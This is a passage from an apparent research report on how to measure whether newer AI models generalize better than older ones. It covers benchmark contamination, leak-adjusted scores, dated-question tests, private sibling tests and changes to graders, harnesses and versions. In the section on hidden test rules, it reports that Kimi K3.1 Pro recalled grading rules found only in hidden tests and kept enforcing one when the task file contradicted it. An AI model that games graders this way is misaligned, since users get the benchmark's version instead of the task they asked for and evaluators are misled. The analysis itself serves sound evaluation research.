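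This is much stronger evidence than a drop on a replica, because nothing in the prompt contained the recited items. It can still overstate or understate leakage. All four models seemed to recite 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test of who or what a blank in a sentence refers to. But its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has just read one can write the other without having seen it before. A model may have memorised items that it never writes after these prompts, so the researchers caution that finding no matches does not prove that the training data were clean. Testing a base model also can't detect anything that leaked during post-training.

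The four base models come from four companies, so these results do not show that leaks grow from one generation to the next. The study's only evidence on successive models concerns hidden grading rules, which Kimi K3.1 recalled more often than Kimi K3.

### What a leak-adjusted score means

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell from 78.0% to 76.5%. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91.2% to 17.2%.

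The adjusted score of 17.2% assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any of the leaked problems on its own, so it does not estimate the model's ability at school maths. The published percentages imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the roughly 262 GSM8K problems it did not recite. DeepSeek solved 84% of the problems it did not recite. The difference is within the margin of error, so the two models may be about equally good. The limits of the adjusted score are even clearer on HumanEval, where only six problems had not leaked. ERNIE solved all six, so its adjusted score of 3.7% was the highest it could have got.

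Even 86% may be too high, since a model that can recite four-fifths of a test has probably seen the rest. The problems that ERNIE recited may also differ in difficulty from the others. The adjusted score is useful for showing how much of a result depends on leaked items, but it shouldn't be used to calculate a generalization gap. If ERNIE scored 85% on a fresh replica, subtracting that from its adjusted score of 17% would give a gap of −68 points.

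When measuring a generalization gap, dropping leaked test items is better than marking them wrong. Evaluators comparing two generations should drop any item that leaked into either model's training data, so that both scores come from the same questions, and report how many items remain.

### Do newer models depend less on leaked answers?

Wu and colleagues dropped contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared models released between 2023 and 2025. They could not see the training data or the models' probabilities, so their method, BenchChecker, works from the text that models write and from the public history of each project. It has two steps:

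1. The first step tests whether the model trained on a project. The researchers look for fragments of code that recur in the project and continue with a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess. They give the model each fragment up to that word and count how often it supplies the word. A count well above what guessing would produce suggests that the project was in the training data.
2. The second step checks whether the project still contained the fix at the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. If it did, they count the task as contaminated.

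On three open models with known training data, the method caught about 98% of the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the clean ones. The researchers then applied it to the best leaderboard entry for each of 15 models. The scores below come from their counts of solved tasks.

| Model | All 500 tasks (%) | Clean tasks only (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Error ratio |
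|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 42.5% | 1.12 |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | 41.2 | 27.3 | 13.9 | 33.8% | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 42.0 | 26.4 | 15.6 | 37.2% | 1.27 |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8 | 74.7 | 4.1 | 5.2% | 1.19 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8 | 64.4 | 7.4 | 10.3% | 1.26 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalize much better, highlighting that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. The first figure is for GPT-4, the only 2023 model in the comparison. The second is for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, which had the smallest drop of the six 2025 models. The other five had drops of up to 14.7%.

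Higher scores alone would have produced most of the fall in the relative drop. Removing the contaminated tasks roughly halves GPT-4's odds of solving a task. If it cut Doubao-Seed's odds by the same factor, that model's score would go from 78.8% to 65.6%, a relative drop of 17%. So even if Doubao-Seed depended on leaked fixes as much as GPT-4 did, on the logit scale, the relative drop would still fall from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 17% for Doubao-Seed, about two-thirds of the reported fall. The same calculation for GPT-5 predicts a relative drop of 21%, which also accounts for about two-thirds of the reported fall.

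DeepSeek-V3 came out eight months after Llama 3 and solved almost the same share of the 500 tasks, but its drop in accuracy was slightly larger. The researchers note that models with higher scores have smaller drops.

The remaining third may reflect real progress, but there are other explanations. The clean tasks are harder than average. Tasks that would take a human engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full test and about 14% of the clean tasks. If we apply each model's success rate at each level of difficulty to the clean tasks, the harder mix explains about 2.5 points of the drop for both GPT-4 and Doubao-Seed. That leaves a drop of about 7 points for GPT-4 and 1.6 points for Doubao-Seed. Chance matters too, because the clean sets have only 132 and 174 tasks. The absolute drop is 5.4 points smaller for Doubao-Seed than for GPT-4, but that difference has a standard error of about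 4 points.

The clean set also grows from 128 tasks for Claude 3, released in March 2024, to 174 for several models from mid-2025, probably because developers keep rewriting their code. Once they replace a fix, the task counts as clean for any model with a later cutoff. But such a model may have trained on older copies of the project that still contained the fix, which would make its drop look too small. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and found that such cases made up only about 3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in The Stack v2, but that collection ends in 2023 and developers have rewritten more code since.

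The trend is weaker on Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test with 128 Java bugs. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a relative drop of 44%, and Llama 4, released nearly a year later, had a drop of 56%, though each solved only four or five of the clean tasks.

### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

An easier check is to use questions with known dates. A model can't have memorised a question written after its training data ended, so testers compare its accuracy on questions from before and after that cutoff. If it scores lower on the later questions, they often take this as a sign that the earlier ones had leaked into the training data.

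Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the result depends on how testers write the questions. They collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step problems based on their theorems. Eight models with cutoffs during this period did slightly better on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 points on average (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8).

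The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank (cloze) questions by removing five terms from each paper's abstract. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on one set of papers, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout lost 0.7 to 2.3 points on another. The smaller losses don't show that the second group memorised less, because the two groups were tested on different papers.

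Rewording problems can also remove an existing decline in scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on problems published after their training cutoffs in LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming contest problems. After o4-mini rewrote the problems while keeping the same solutions, the decline was no longer clear.

To find out why, they used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers known to be in it. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The paper behind the question ranked first for 77.5% of the cloze questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. The model had trained on all 40 papers, but it relied heavily on them only for the cloze questions, which repeat the abstract's wording. So even if scores on a model-written test don't decline after the cutoff, the model may have trained on the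 papers behind it. This is partly good news for measuring a gap, because questions that a model can't answer from memory are a better test of the skill.

A model can also score lower on questions from after its cutoff for reasons other than contamination. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new medical cases every week from online communities where verified doctors answer questions. Of the 38 models tested, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the whole set, by at most 4.0 points. The researchers attribute the declines to contamination and to outdated medical knowledge.

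They tried to separate lack of knowledge from poor reasoning by giving six models access to medical documents on cases from January 2026.

| Model | All cases (%) | January 2026 cases (%) | January 2026 cases with documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

The documents recovered all of Qwen3-14B's loss and most of Grok's, but little of GPT-5.2's. This suggests that missing knowledge, which is a real weakness and not contamination, explains part of the decline for some models. However, the researchers did not give the models documents for the older cases. If documents help equally on all cases, the recovery doesn't show that the new cases needed newer knowledge. The January cases may also be harder, since nobody controls what patients ask from month to month. Conversely,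 Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that their models may have improved after the cutoff because more recent papers led to easier questions.

The newer model usually has a later training cutoff, which complicates the comparison. Suppose the older model's data end in December 2023 and the newer one's in December 2024. Questions from 2024 are new to the older model, but the newer one may have seen them, so a gap measured on those questions could shrink through contamination alone. Comparing the two models requires a shifted test made only of questions from after December 2024, even though that leaves fewer questions.

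An older model can also help measure changes in difficulty. If its cutoff comes before all the questions, it can't have memorised any of them, so a lower score on the later questions suggests that they are harder. Suppose its score falls from 60% on the earlier questions to 55% on the later ones, while a newer model, whose cutoff lies between the two sets, falls from 80% to 72%. If the newer model's score had fallen by the same amount as the older model's on the logit scale, it would be about 76.5%. The remaining 4.5-point drop could come from leaked questions, or from facts that the newer model legitimately learned about the earlier period.

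## Was the weakness fixed in general, or only on the tested cases?

A newer model can close a gap without having seen any items from the test. Suppose a shifted test adds an irrelevant clause to each maths problem, as one experiment in the GSM-Symbolic study did, and an older model does badly on it. The developer notices and trains the successor on 100,000 new problems with irrelevant clauses, none of them from the test, and the successor's score on the test rises. This is a targeted fix, which means training aimed at a known weakness or benchmark without using the test items. The successor may now be better at ignoring irrelevant information of any kind, or only at ignoring it in short maths problems, and its score on that test is the same either way.

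*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al.) calls this practice benchmaxxing and distinguishes it from leaks. The forms it lists include making up examples similar to the test's, tuning to the test's answer format and guessing what its grader rewards.

### Closing a gap without a leak

Look-alike problems work because test items made by one recipe resemble each other. If most of the irrelevant clauses mention size or colour ("three of the apples were green"), a model can learn to skip any clause about size or colour. That habit closes the gap on the test but would lead to a wrong answer on a problem where green apples cost more.

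A developer can build practice environments for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, that copy a benchmark's setup, kinds of task and automatic checks. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to reward the attempts that pass. The model may become a better programmer, but it may also learn where to put its output for this kind of checker.

*TransHarness* (2026) measures how close practice tasks are to the test for the software around a model, which developers can also tune on a benchmark. It compares the mix of task types in the practice set with the mix in the test, and a distance of zero means the two mixes are identical. For DeepSWE, a programming test, the distance was 0.041 when the practice tasks came from the benchmark itself and 0.470 when they came from an independent collection.

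Format training can close a gap without changing the model's reasoning. Suppose a model finds the right answer to 90% of the questions on both the original and the shifted test, but the shifted test requires an unfamiliar answer layout, which the model gets right only 80% of the time. Under exact-match scoring, it gets 72% on the shifted test, a gap of 18 points. A few thousand practice examples in that layout could remove the whole gap.

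### Changing the tasks that models do well

*MaxxBench* (Lo and Lo, 2026) looked for narrow gains by altering tasks from DeepSWE, on which models already had high scores. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 long programming tasks across 91 open-source projects, written from scratch and never added to the projects. A model therefore can't pick up the answers from a public copy of a project, as it can with SWE-bench Verified. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and checks to match. Many agents' scores fell sharply.

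Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two recent models, giving each model four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. The intervals below treat all attempts as independent.

| Model | Original tasks (%) | Altered tasks (%) | Drop (points) | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8 | 62.5 | 13.3 | 5 to 22 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8 | 68.0 | 15.8 | 8 to 24 |

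Both models almost certainly do worse on the altered tasks, but we can't tell from the data which of them loses more. The difference between the two drops is 2.5 points, with a standard error of 5.9 points. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more, which is as large as the drops themselves. Detecting a true difference of 2.5 points would take about 3,800 tasks. These figures are rough because they ignore the grouping of attempts by task and the pairing of altered tasks with their originals.

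Qin and colleagues suggest that frontier models may be overfitting to specific benchmarks, which is plausible, but the altered tasks could also be harder. An unusual requirement gives human engineers as well as models something more to get wrong, and we don't know how engineers would score on the two versions. The comparison also leaves out both models' predecessors, so it can't show whether the drop grew or shrank from one release to the next.

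### Rules that only the grader should know

Some automatic checks enforce requirements that are missing from the task description. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task is to phase out a feature, and the hidden test passes a solution only if its warning message has one exact wording, which the task description doesn't include. A good solution with a different message fails, so a model that somehow knows the wording has an advantage even if it is no better at programming.

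*Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, 2026) examines whether models know the hidden tests in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of realistic command-line tasks for agents. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the hidden rule.

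The two models are a good pair for studying what changed between releases because they share a base. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out three months earlier. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company says it used substantially more reinforcement learning for the new model, across hundreds of kinds of task. The new behaviour therefore most likely comes from post-training.

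Qin and colleagues repeated the test in two ways. In one, each model solved the tasks normally, and an automatic judge checked whether it had stated a hidden rule that was not in the instructions or in anything it had read while working. In the other, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it had received, and the judge checked the list. Each model had one attempt per task.

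| Setting | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solving normally | 1 of 63 tasks (1.6%) | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) |
| Listing its instructions | 6 of 66 tasks (9.1%) | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) |

A difference as large as nine tasks against one would occur by chance only about 1% or 2% of the time, and the difference in the second row is almost certainly not due to chance. The 14.3% is lower than Schaeffer and Räuker's 23.3%, but with 63 tasks its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 25%, so the two results are compatible.

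Some of these cases may be informed guesses. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Textbooks give fairly standard ranges for choir voices, so a model could produce similar ones from general knowledge. Kimi K3 has the same base and matched on 9.1% of tasks, which gives some idea of how often guesses and the judge's mistakes produce a match.

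Another case is harder to explain this way. In a task about the radioactivity of food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to make it, but left it out because it wrongly concluded that its instructions forbade it. Its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

How K3.1 Pro learned these rules is unknown. The tests may have leaked into its training data, but it could also have learned the rules by trial and error in a practice environment with the same checks, where only attempts that follow the rules earn a reward. The effect on the score is also unclear. If every stated rule turned a failure into a pass, the nine tasks would be worth 14 points, but K3.1 Pro would probably have passed some of them anyway. It may also follow rules it never states, which the judge would miss.

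### A private sibling test

To find out how much of an improvement is general, evaluators can write a sibling test and keep it private. The sibling test uses different material to test the same weakness as the public shifted test. If the public test adds irrelevant clauses about size and colour to school maths problems, the sibling might add irrelevant prices instead, or put irrelevant sentences into recipes that the model has to scale up. The evaluators then give both tests to the older and the newer model.

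| | Older model | Newer model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test (%) | 90 | 92 | +2 |
| Public shifted test (%) | 70 | 87 | +17 |
| Private sibling (%) | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Public gap (points) | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| Sibling gap (points) | 20 | 17 | −3 |

The public gap fell by 15 points and the sibling's by 3. So 3 points of the improvement are general, in the sense that they carried over to material the developer could not have aimed at, and the other 12 are specific to the public test. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences:

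specific part = (fall in the public gap) − (fall in the sibling gap)

Both gaps are measured from the same original test, so its scores cancel, and the specific part is the rise on the public test minus the rise on the sibling, 17 − 5. A leak of the original test therefore can't distort the specific part, but it can distort the general part, which depends on the original scores.

With 1,000 independent questions in each test, the specific part has a standard error of 2.7 points, so its 12 points are clearly more than noise. The general part has a standard error of 2.4 points, so its 3 points could be noise. Private questions are expensive to write, but a sibling test of only 100 questions would raise the standard error of the specific part to 6.6 points, and a 12-point difference would then be not quite significant.

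### What the calculation assumes

The main assumption is that without the targeted fix both gaps would have fallen by the same number of points. This is more believable if the older model scores about the same on both tests, because a percentage point doesn't represent the same improvement at every score. If the older model had scored 70% on the public test but 50% on the sibling, multiplying its odds of a right answer by about 2.9 on both would have raised the scores to 87% and 74%, gains of 17 and 24 points. In the table the starting scores are equal, so the public test shows the larger improvement on any scale that keeps the order of the scores.

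Evaluators can check the assumption on two older generations released before the public test existed. No developer could have aimed at the test then, so if the assumption holds, both gaps should have changed by similar amounts from one generation to the next.

The sibling must also test the same weakness. If its recipes also require unit conversions, a newer model might ignore every irrelevant sentence and still fail on the conversions, and its progress would wrongly appear in the calculation as specific to the public test.

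The design can't distinguish a targeted fix from a leak, because both raise the public score and leave the sibling's score unchanged. Evaluators would have to look for leaked items separately, using the methods in the previous section. The general part of the improvement also doesn't show that the developer did no targeted training, since such training can teach something that carries over to other cases.

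Finally, the sibling has to stay private from the developer. Evaluation companies such as Scale Labs already keep some datasets private to prevent overfitting. But the developer may see the questions during testing, so it is safest to use a sibling for only one comparison and to test both models at about the same time.

### One sibling may not be enough

The choice of second test can change whether an improvement appears to carry over. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tuned agent software on command-line tasks, froze eight of the resulting versions and tested them on other work. On DeepSWE's programming tasks, seven of the eight could solve a wider range of tasks than the untuned software. On a set of general tasks, however, seven of the eight could solve a narrower range.

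The answer also depended on what the study measured. The four versions whose source code the tuning could change became slightly less consistent on the programming tasks, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but more consistent on the general tasks.

It is therefore better to write several siblings at increasing distances from the public test. For the maths example, the nearest could add new irrelevant clauses to school maths problems, the next could add them to recipes, and the furthest could add irrelevant paragraphs to a legal contract. The results then show how far the improvement extends. A fix that works for maths problems and recipes but not for contracts is still useful, and describing it that way is more informative than calling it general or specific.

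*TransHarness* includes a test on tasks fairly similar to those used for tuning. It labels every task by which of eight requirements it has, then looks at the test tasks whose exact combination of requirements never appeared in the tuning tasks. On these, tuning with independent tasks raised two agent programs' DeepSWE scores by 14.6 and 25.0 points. This suggests that tuning can carry over to new combinations, but only 16 DeepSWE tasks qualified, so a gain of 25 points equals four tasks.

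### Is it cheating or ordinary learning?

One view is that a targeted fix is just training. A developer who finds that irrelevant clauses cause a model to make mistakes should give it practice with them, just as a teacher sets more fractions for a class that is bad at fractions. Benchmarks also shape training less directly. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, an RLHF Book lecture on how developers test models, Lambert notes that developers use benchmark numbers to guide every training decision the course covers, including the mix of data and the choice of which version to release. On this view, training for a skill can't be clearly separated from training for the test of it.

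Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that we almost never care about the particular items in a benchmark, and that we report the score because we expect it to generalise. On the opposing view, training on close copies of the items undermines that expectation, even if the model never sees the items themselves. A learner driver who rehearses the examiner's usual routes has not seen the test either, but passing it is then weaker evidence of how they will drive in another town.

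Both views can be right about the same training run because they concern different claims. A developer can fairly cite the public test to show that a new model makes fewer mistakes on school maths problems with irrelevant clauses. Claiming that the model can now tell relevant from irrelevant information requires a sibling test, or the developer should at least disclose that the training included problems like those in the public test.

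Learning hidden grading rules is much harder to defend as ordinary learning than practicing with irrelevant clauses. That practice teaches something a user might want, while the exact wording of one project's warning message is useless anywhere else. Learning such rules can also do harm, because a user who wants something slightly different from the benchmark's version of a task could get the benchmark's version. When Schaeffer and Räuker changed the task file, K3.1 Pro followed the rule it had learned instead of the file.

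## Did both generations take the same test under the same conditions?

A gap can also shrink because the test changed. Comparisons between generations often set a new model's scores beside figures published when the older one came out. Since then, the test's maintainers may have corrected its questions or its grader, and evaluators may have switched to better software or allowed more time. For any one test, the difference between the two published scores splits into two parts:

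newer model's new score − older model's old score = (newer model's new score − older model's new score) + (older model's new score − older model's old score)

Suppose the new model's score comes from the current test version and conditions, and the old model's score comes from earlier ones. The difference between the scores then combines the change in model with the change in testing. The change in testing can have a large effect, and that effect can differ between the original test and the shifted one, which changes the gap.

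### Repaired questions and graders

WorkBench is a set of 690 simulated office tasks, such as booking meetings and sending emails. GPT-4, the best agent in March 2024, completed 43% of them. Styles and Miller (2026) report in *WorkBench Revisited* that Claude Fable 5 completed 98% in June 2026, but they had corrected the benchmark in between. For example, one original task asked the agent to move a meeting later than the task's own working-hours rule allowed, and the grader marked a correct refusal as wrong.

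To measure the effect of the corrections, Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 on both versions. It scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the new one, so the corrections account for 8 points of the 55-point rise from 43% to 98%. Another 6 points are the difference between GPT-4's 2024 score and its rerun on the same uncorrected tasks, perhaps because of different agent software or chance. That leaves about 41 points for the newer model, but they warn that some of those may come from memorised answers, since the tasks have been public since 2024. If WorkBench were the shifted test and the original test had stayed the same, the corrections alone would have cut GPT-4's gap by 8 points.

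Repairing a benchmark can raise or lower scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, released the result as version 2.1, and ran 19 agents on both versions. The average pass rate on polyglot-c-py rose from 5% to 80% because the old grader had rejected valid solutions. On overfull-hbox it fell from 53% to 37%, because a faulty setup had left the old grader without a correct answer to compare with, so it accepted wrong outputs.

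After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, gained over 7 points more than the overall trend, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and a fair grader makes little difference to an agent that rarely solves hard tasks. A repair made between two releases can therefore raise a strong new model's score more than it would have raised its predecessor's.

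A stricter grader lowers scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the automatic checks for half of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. One old check tried only passwords stored as text, so it passed 25 fixes that failed on other kinds of password. The stronger checks rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 fixes from the top 30 agents that had passed the old checks. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the second, which used Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, so the original leader went from 1.4 points ahead to 3.2 points behind. Language models wrote the new checks, so some rejections may be wrong, although one step of the method loosens checks tied to one particular solution.

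Stricter grading lowered scores by 14.6 points on average on SWE-bench Verified and by 16.5 on 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, according to Yu and colleagues. If Verified is the original test and Pro the shifted one, stricter grading would widen the gap by about 2 points. The drop would probably be smaller on the full Pro test, because the researchers sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed. Stricter grading can't lower scores on tasks that every agent already fails.

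Flaws are also more common in some kinds of test than in others. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. Human reviewers checked a sample of 56 major findings and fully confirmed 73% of them.

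The auditor found more major flaws when it could also read trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents' attempts. Removing the flagged tasks changed the order of models on public leaderboards and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. An auditor that sees failed attempts might flag tasks simply because agents failed them, which would automatically raise scores on the remaining tasks, but Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report a test that found no sign of this. Their filter raises scores on the benchmark by removing tasks that reject good work, while the stronger checks lower scores by catching bad work that used to pass.

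### Agent software, tools and time

Changing the harness can raise a score as much as repairing the model can. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. The model usually matters too. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and the later Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with the same simple harness. Developers' own scores for their models also run 2 to 4 points above the best results with open-source harnesses, so a developer's score for a new model shouldn't be compared with an old model's result from an open-source harness.

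Some reported harness effects may be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that most earlier comparisons ran each harness only once, and finds that no harness leads consistently across seven models. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a poor score can be due to the connection rather than the harness.

Changing a tool affects only the tasks that need it. WorkBench's task-search tool used to return at most five results, which made it impossible to find out who had the fewest tasks. Styles and Miller raised the limit to 200. If only the shifted test needs such a tool, improving the tool raises *b* without changing *a*.

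Time limits affect long tasks most. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. If the shifted tasks are longer than the original tasks, a faster model will have a smaller gap even if it is no better at unfamiliar work. Extra room for reasoning can shrink the gap in a similar way, which is one possible reason for o4-mini's small gap on two-step questions.

Running two models with identical settings can still put one at a disadvantage. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test whose software cut off each answer at the first line break. That suits a model that answers immediately, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software stopped it before it answered. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before grading, raised its score by 85.9 points. An old script can therefore make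 a newer model look far worse than its predecessor. Before trusting either score, evaluators should try several prompts and read a sample of raw answers from both models.

### When another model answers

The model named on a leaderboard may not have answered every question. Anthropic says its safety checks send some higher-risk requests to a less capable model and block others. Evaluators have to decide how to count those questions.

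*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two sets of scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the model scored 93.2% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. The company's overall index changed only from 75.1% to 74.9%. If the original test were a general one and the shifted test a science one, the way refusals are scored could by itself create or remove a gap of more than 30 points.

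The safety checks can also change while the model's name stays the same. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares two releases of Fable 5. The second had a new cybersecurity check that sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Scores on software integration tasks fell from 61.3% to 59.3%, while scores on debugging from system logs fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The debugging score went from about 8 points above the integration score to 9 points below it.

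A third option is to leave the affected tasks out. On Accelerate Bench, where agents make scientific programs run faster, a safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, report the model's score as 59.4% with those runs counted as zero and 65.6% without them. Using a sister model's results on the three tasks would give 65.2%. Counting the substitute's answers shows what users receive if their service uses the same substitute. For a claim about the model's own ability to generalize, both generations should be scored only on questions that both answered themselves, and the report should state how many questions were excluded from each test.

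### Rerunning the older model

Evaluators can correct for a changed test by running the older model on the new version, under the new conditions, and publishing its scores on both versions. To measure a gap, they need to rerun the older model on both the original test and the shifted one. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends numbering benchmark versions so that readers can see which scores are comparable.

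Accelerate Bench shows what happens without a rerun. Its score is the average share of running time that an agent saves. Version 1.1 rewrote every task description, fixed several graders and moved to another computing platform. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, took both versions.

| Comparison | GLM-5.2 (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on version 1.0 | 19.9 | 28.1 | 8.2 |
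| Both on version 1.1 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.2 on 1.0, GLM-5.3 on 1.1 | 19.9 | 39.7 | 19.8 |

Mixing the versions more than doubles the apparent improvement. The first row isn't quite a fair comparison either, because GLM-5.3 ran at maximum reasoning effort on version 1.0 and GLM-5.2 did not. On version 1.1 both ran at the same setting. Repeated runs of two other agents had standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points, so the difference between 8.2 and 5.7 could be chance, but 19.8 is well outside that range. Liu and colleagues never compare scores across versions.

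### If the older model is gone

Companies often withdraw models before anyone can rerun them. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of a named model in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the company had already withdrawn the model by publication or was due to withdraw it within the next two years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available about two months after its measurements ended.

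If the older model's answers are still available, evaluators can regrade them with the new grader, as Yu and colleagues did with the leaderboard agents' fixes. This isolates the effect of the grader change because the answers stay the same. Regrading can't correct for changes to the questions, tools or time limits.

If results are published for every item, evaluators can instead compare the models on the items that were not repaired, as long as the newer model also runs under the old conditions. Terminal-Bench has 61 such tasks. They are easier than the full set because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the result may not hold for hard tasks.

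Running the newer model on the old version of a benchmark may not reproduce the conditions the older model faced. Twelve of the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks had problems because software packages, websites or other outside resources had changed since the benchmark's release. The newer model could fail these tasks because of changes that happened after the older model was tested.

Scores from models that took both versions can also be used to convert old scores to new ones. Across Buchanan and colleagues' 19 agents, the new score is about 1.04 times the old one plus 2.1 points, so an agent with 50% on version 2.0 should get about 54% on version 2.1. But one agent's score was more than 7 points from the formula's prediction, and a gap needs a conversion for each test, so the error could easily be larger than the change in the gap.

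METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 when it updated its estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that it completes half the time. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times GPT-4's by the old estimates and 59 times by the new ones. Mixing old and new estimates by dividing GPT-5's new figure by GPT-4's old one would give 25. All these estimates have wide margins of error.

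For the oldest models, METR kept the old estimates and fitted a combined trend. It also published a separate trend for models since 2023, with both the old and new estimates. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both its old and new testing software, and found that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes in the estimates.

It is best to act while a model is still available. METR tested two models on the new tasks shortly before the models were withdrawn. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of a model and, where long-term checks matter, using open models, whose parameters anyone can store. If none of these options is available, evaluators should report that the change in the gap is unknown.

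### Equal budgets or each model at its best

Even when both models are available, evaluators have to decide what counts as a fair comparison. One rule gives both models the same budget, such as ten minutes per task. The other lets each model use the harness, reasoning effort and time that suit it best. The two rules can lead to different conclusions about the gap, for example if the shifted tasks take longer than the original ones.

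| Rule | Older model: *a*, *b* (%) | Older model's gap (points) | Newer model: *a*, *b* (%) | Newer model's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes per task | 74, 44 | 30 | 82, 70 | 12 |
| As long as each model needs | 78, 66 | 12 | 84, 74 | 10 |

With a ten-minute limit, the gap falls by 18 points, which is the relevant figure for someone who can't wait longer. Without the limit, it falls by only 2, because most of the older model's extra failures came from slowness. The newer model therefore copes much better with unfamiliar tasks only when time is limited to ten minutes.

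Similarly, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in a basic one called Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that difference disappeared.

An equal budget also needs a unit, because equal money, equal time and equal numbers of tokens would give quite different comparisons. Styles and Miller estimate that a WorkBench task costs about 31 cents with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.3 cents with Qwen3.5, so equal spending would allow the newer model about a hundred attempts for each one by the older model.

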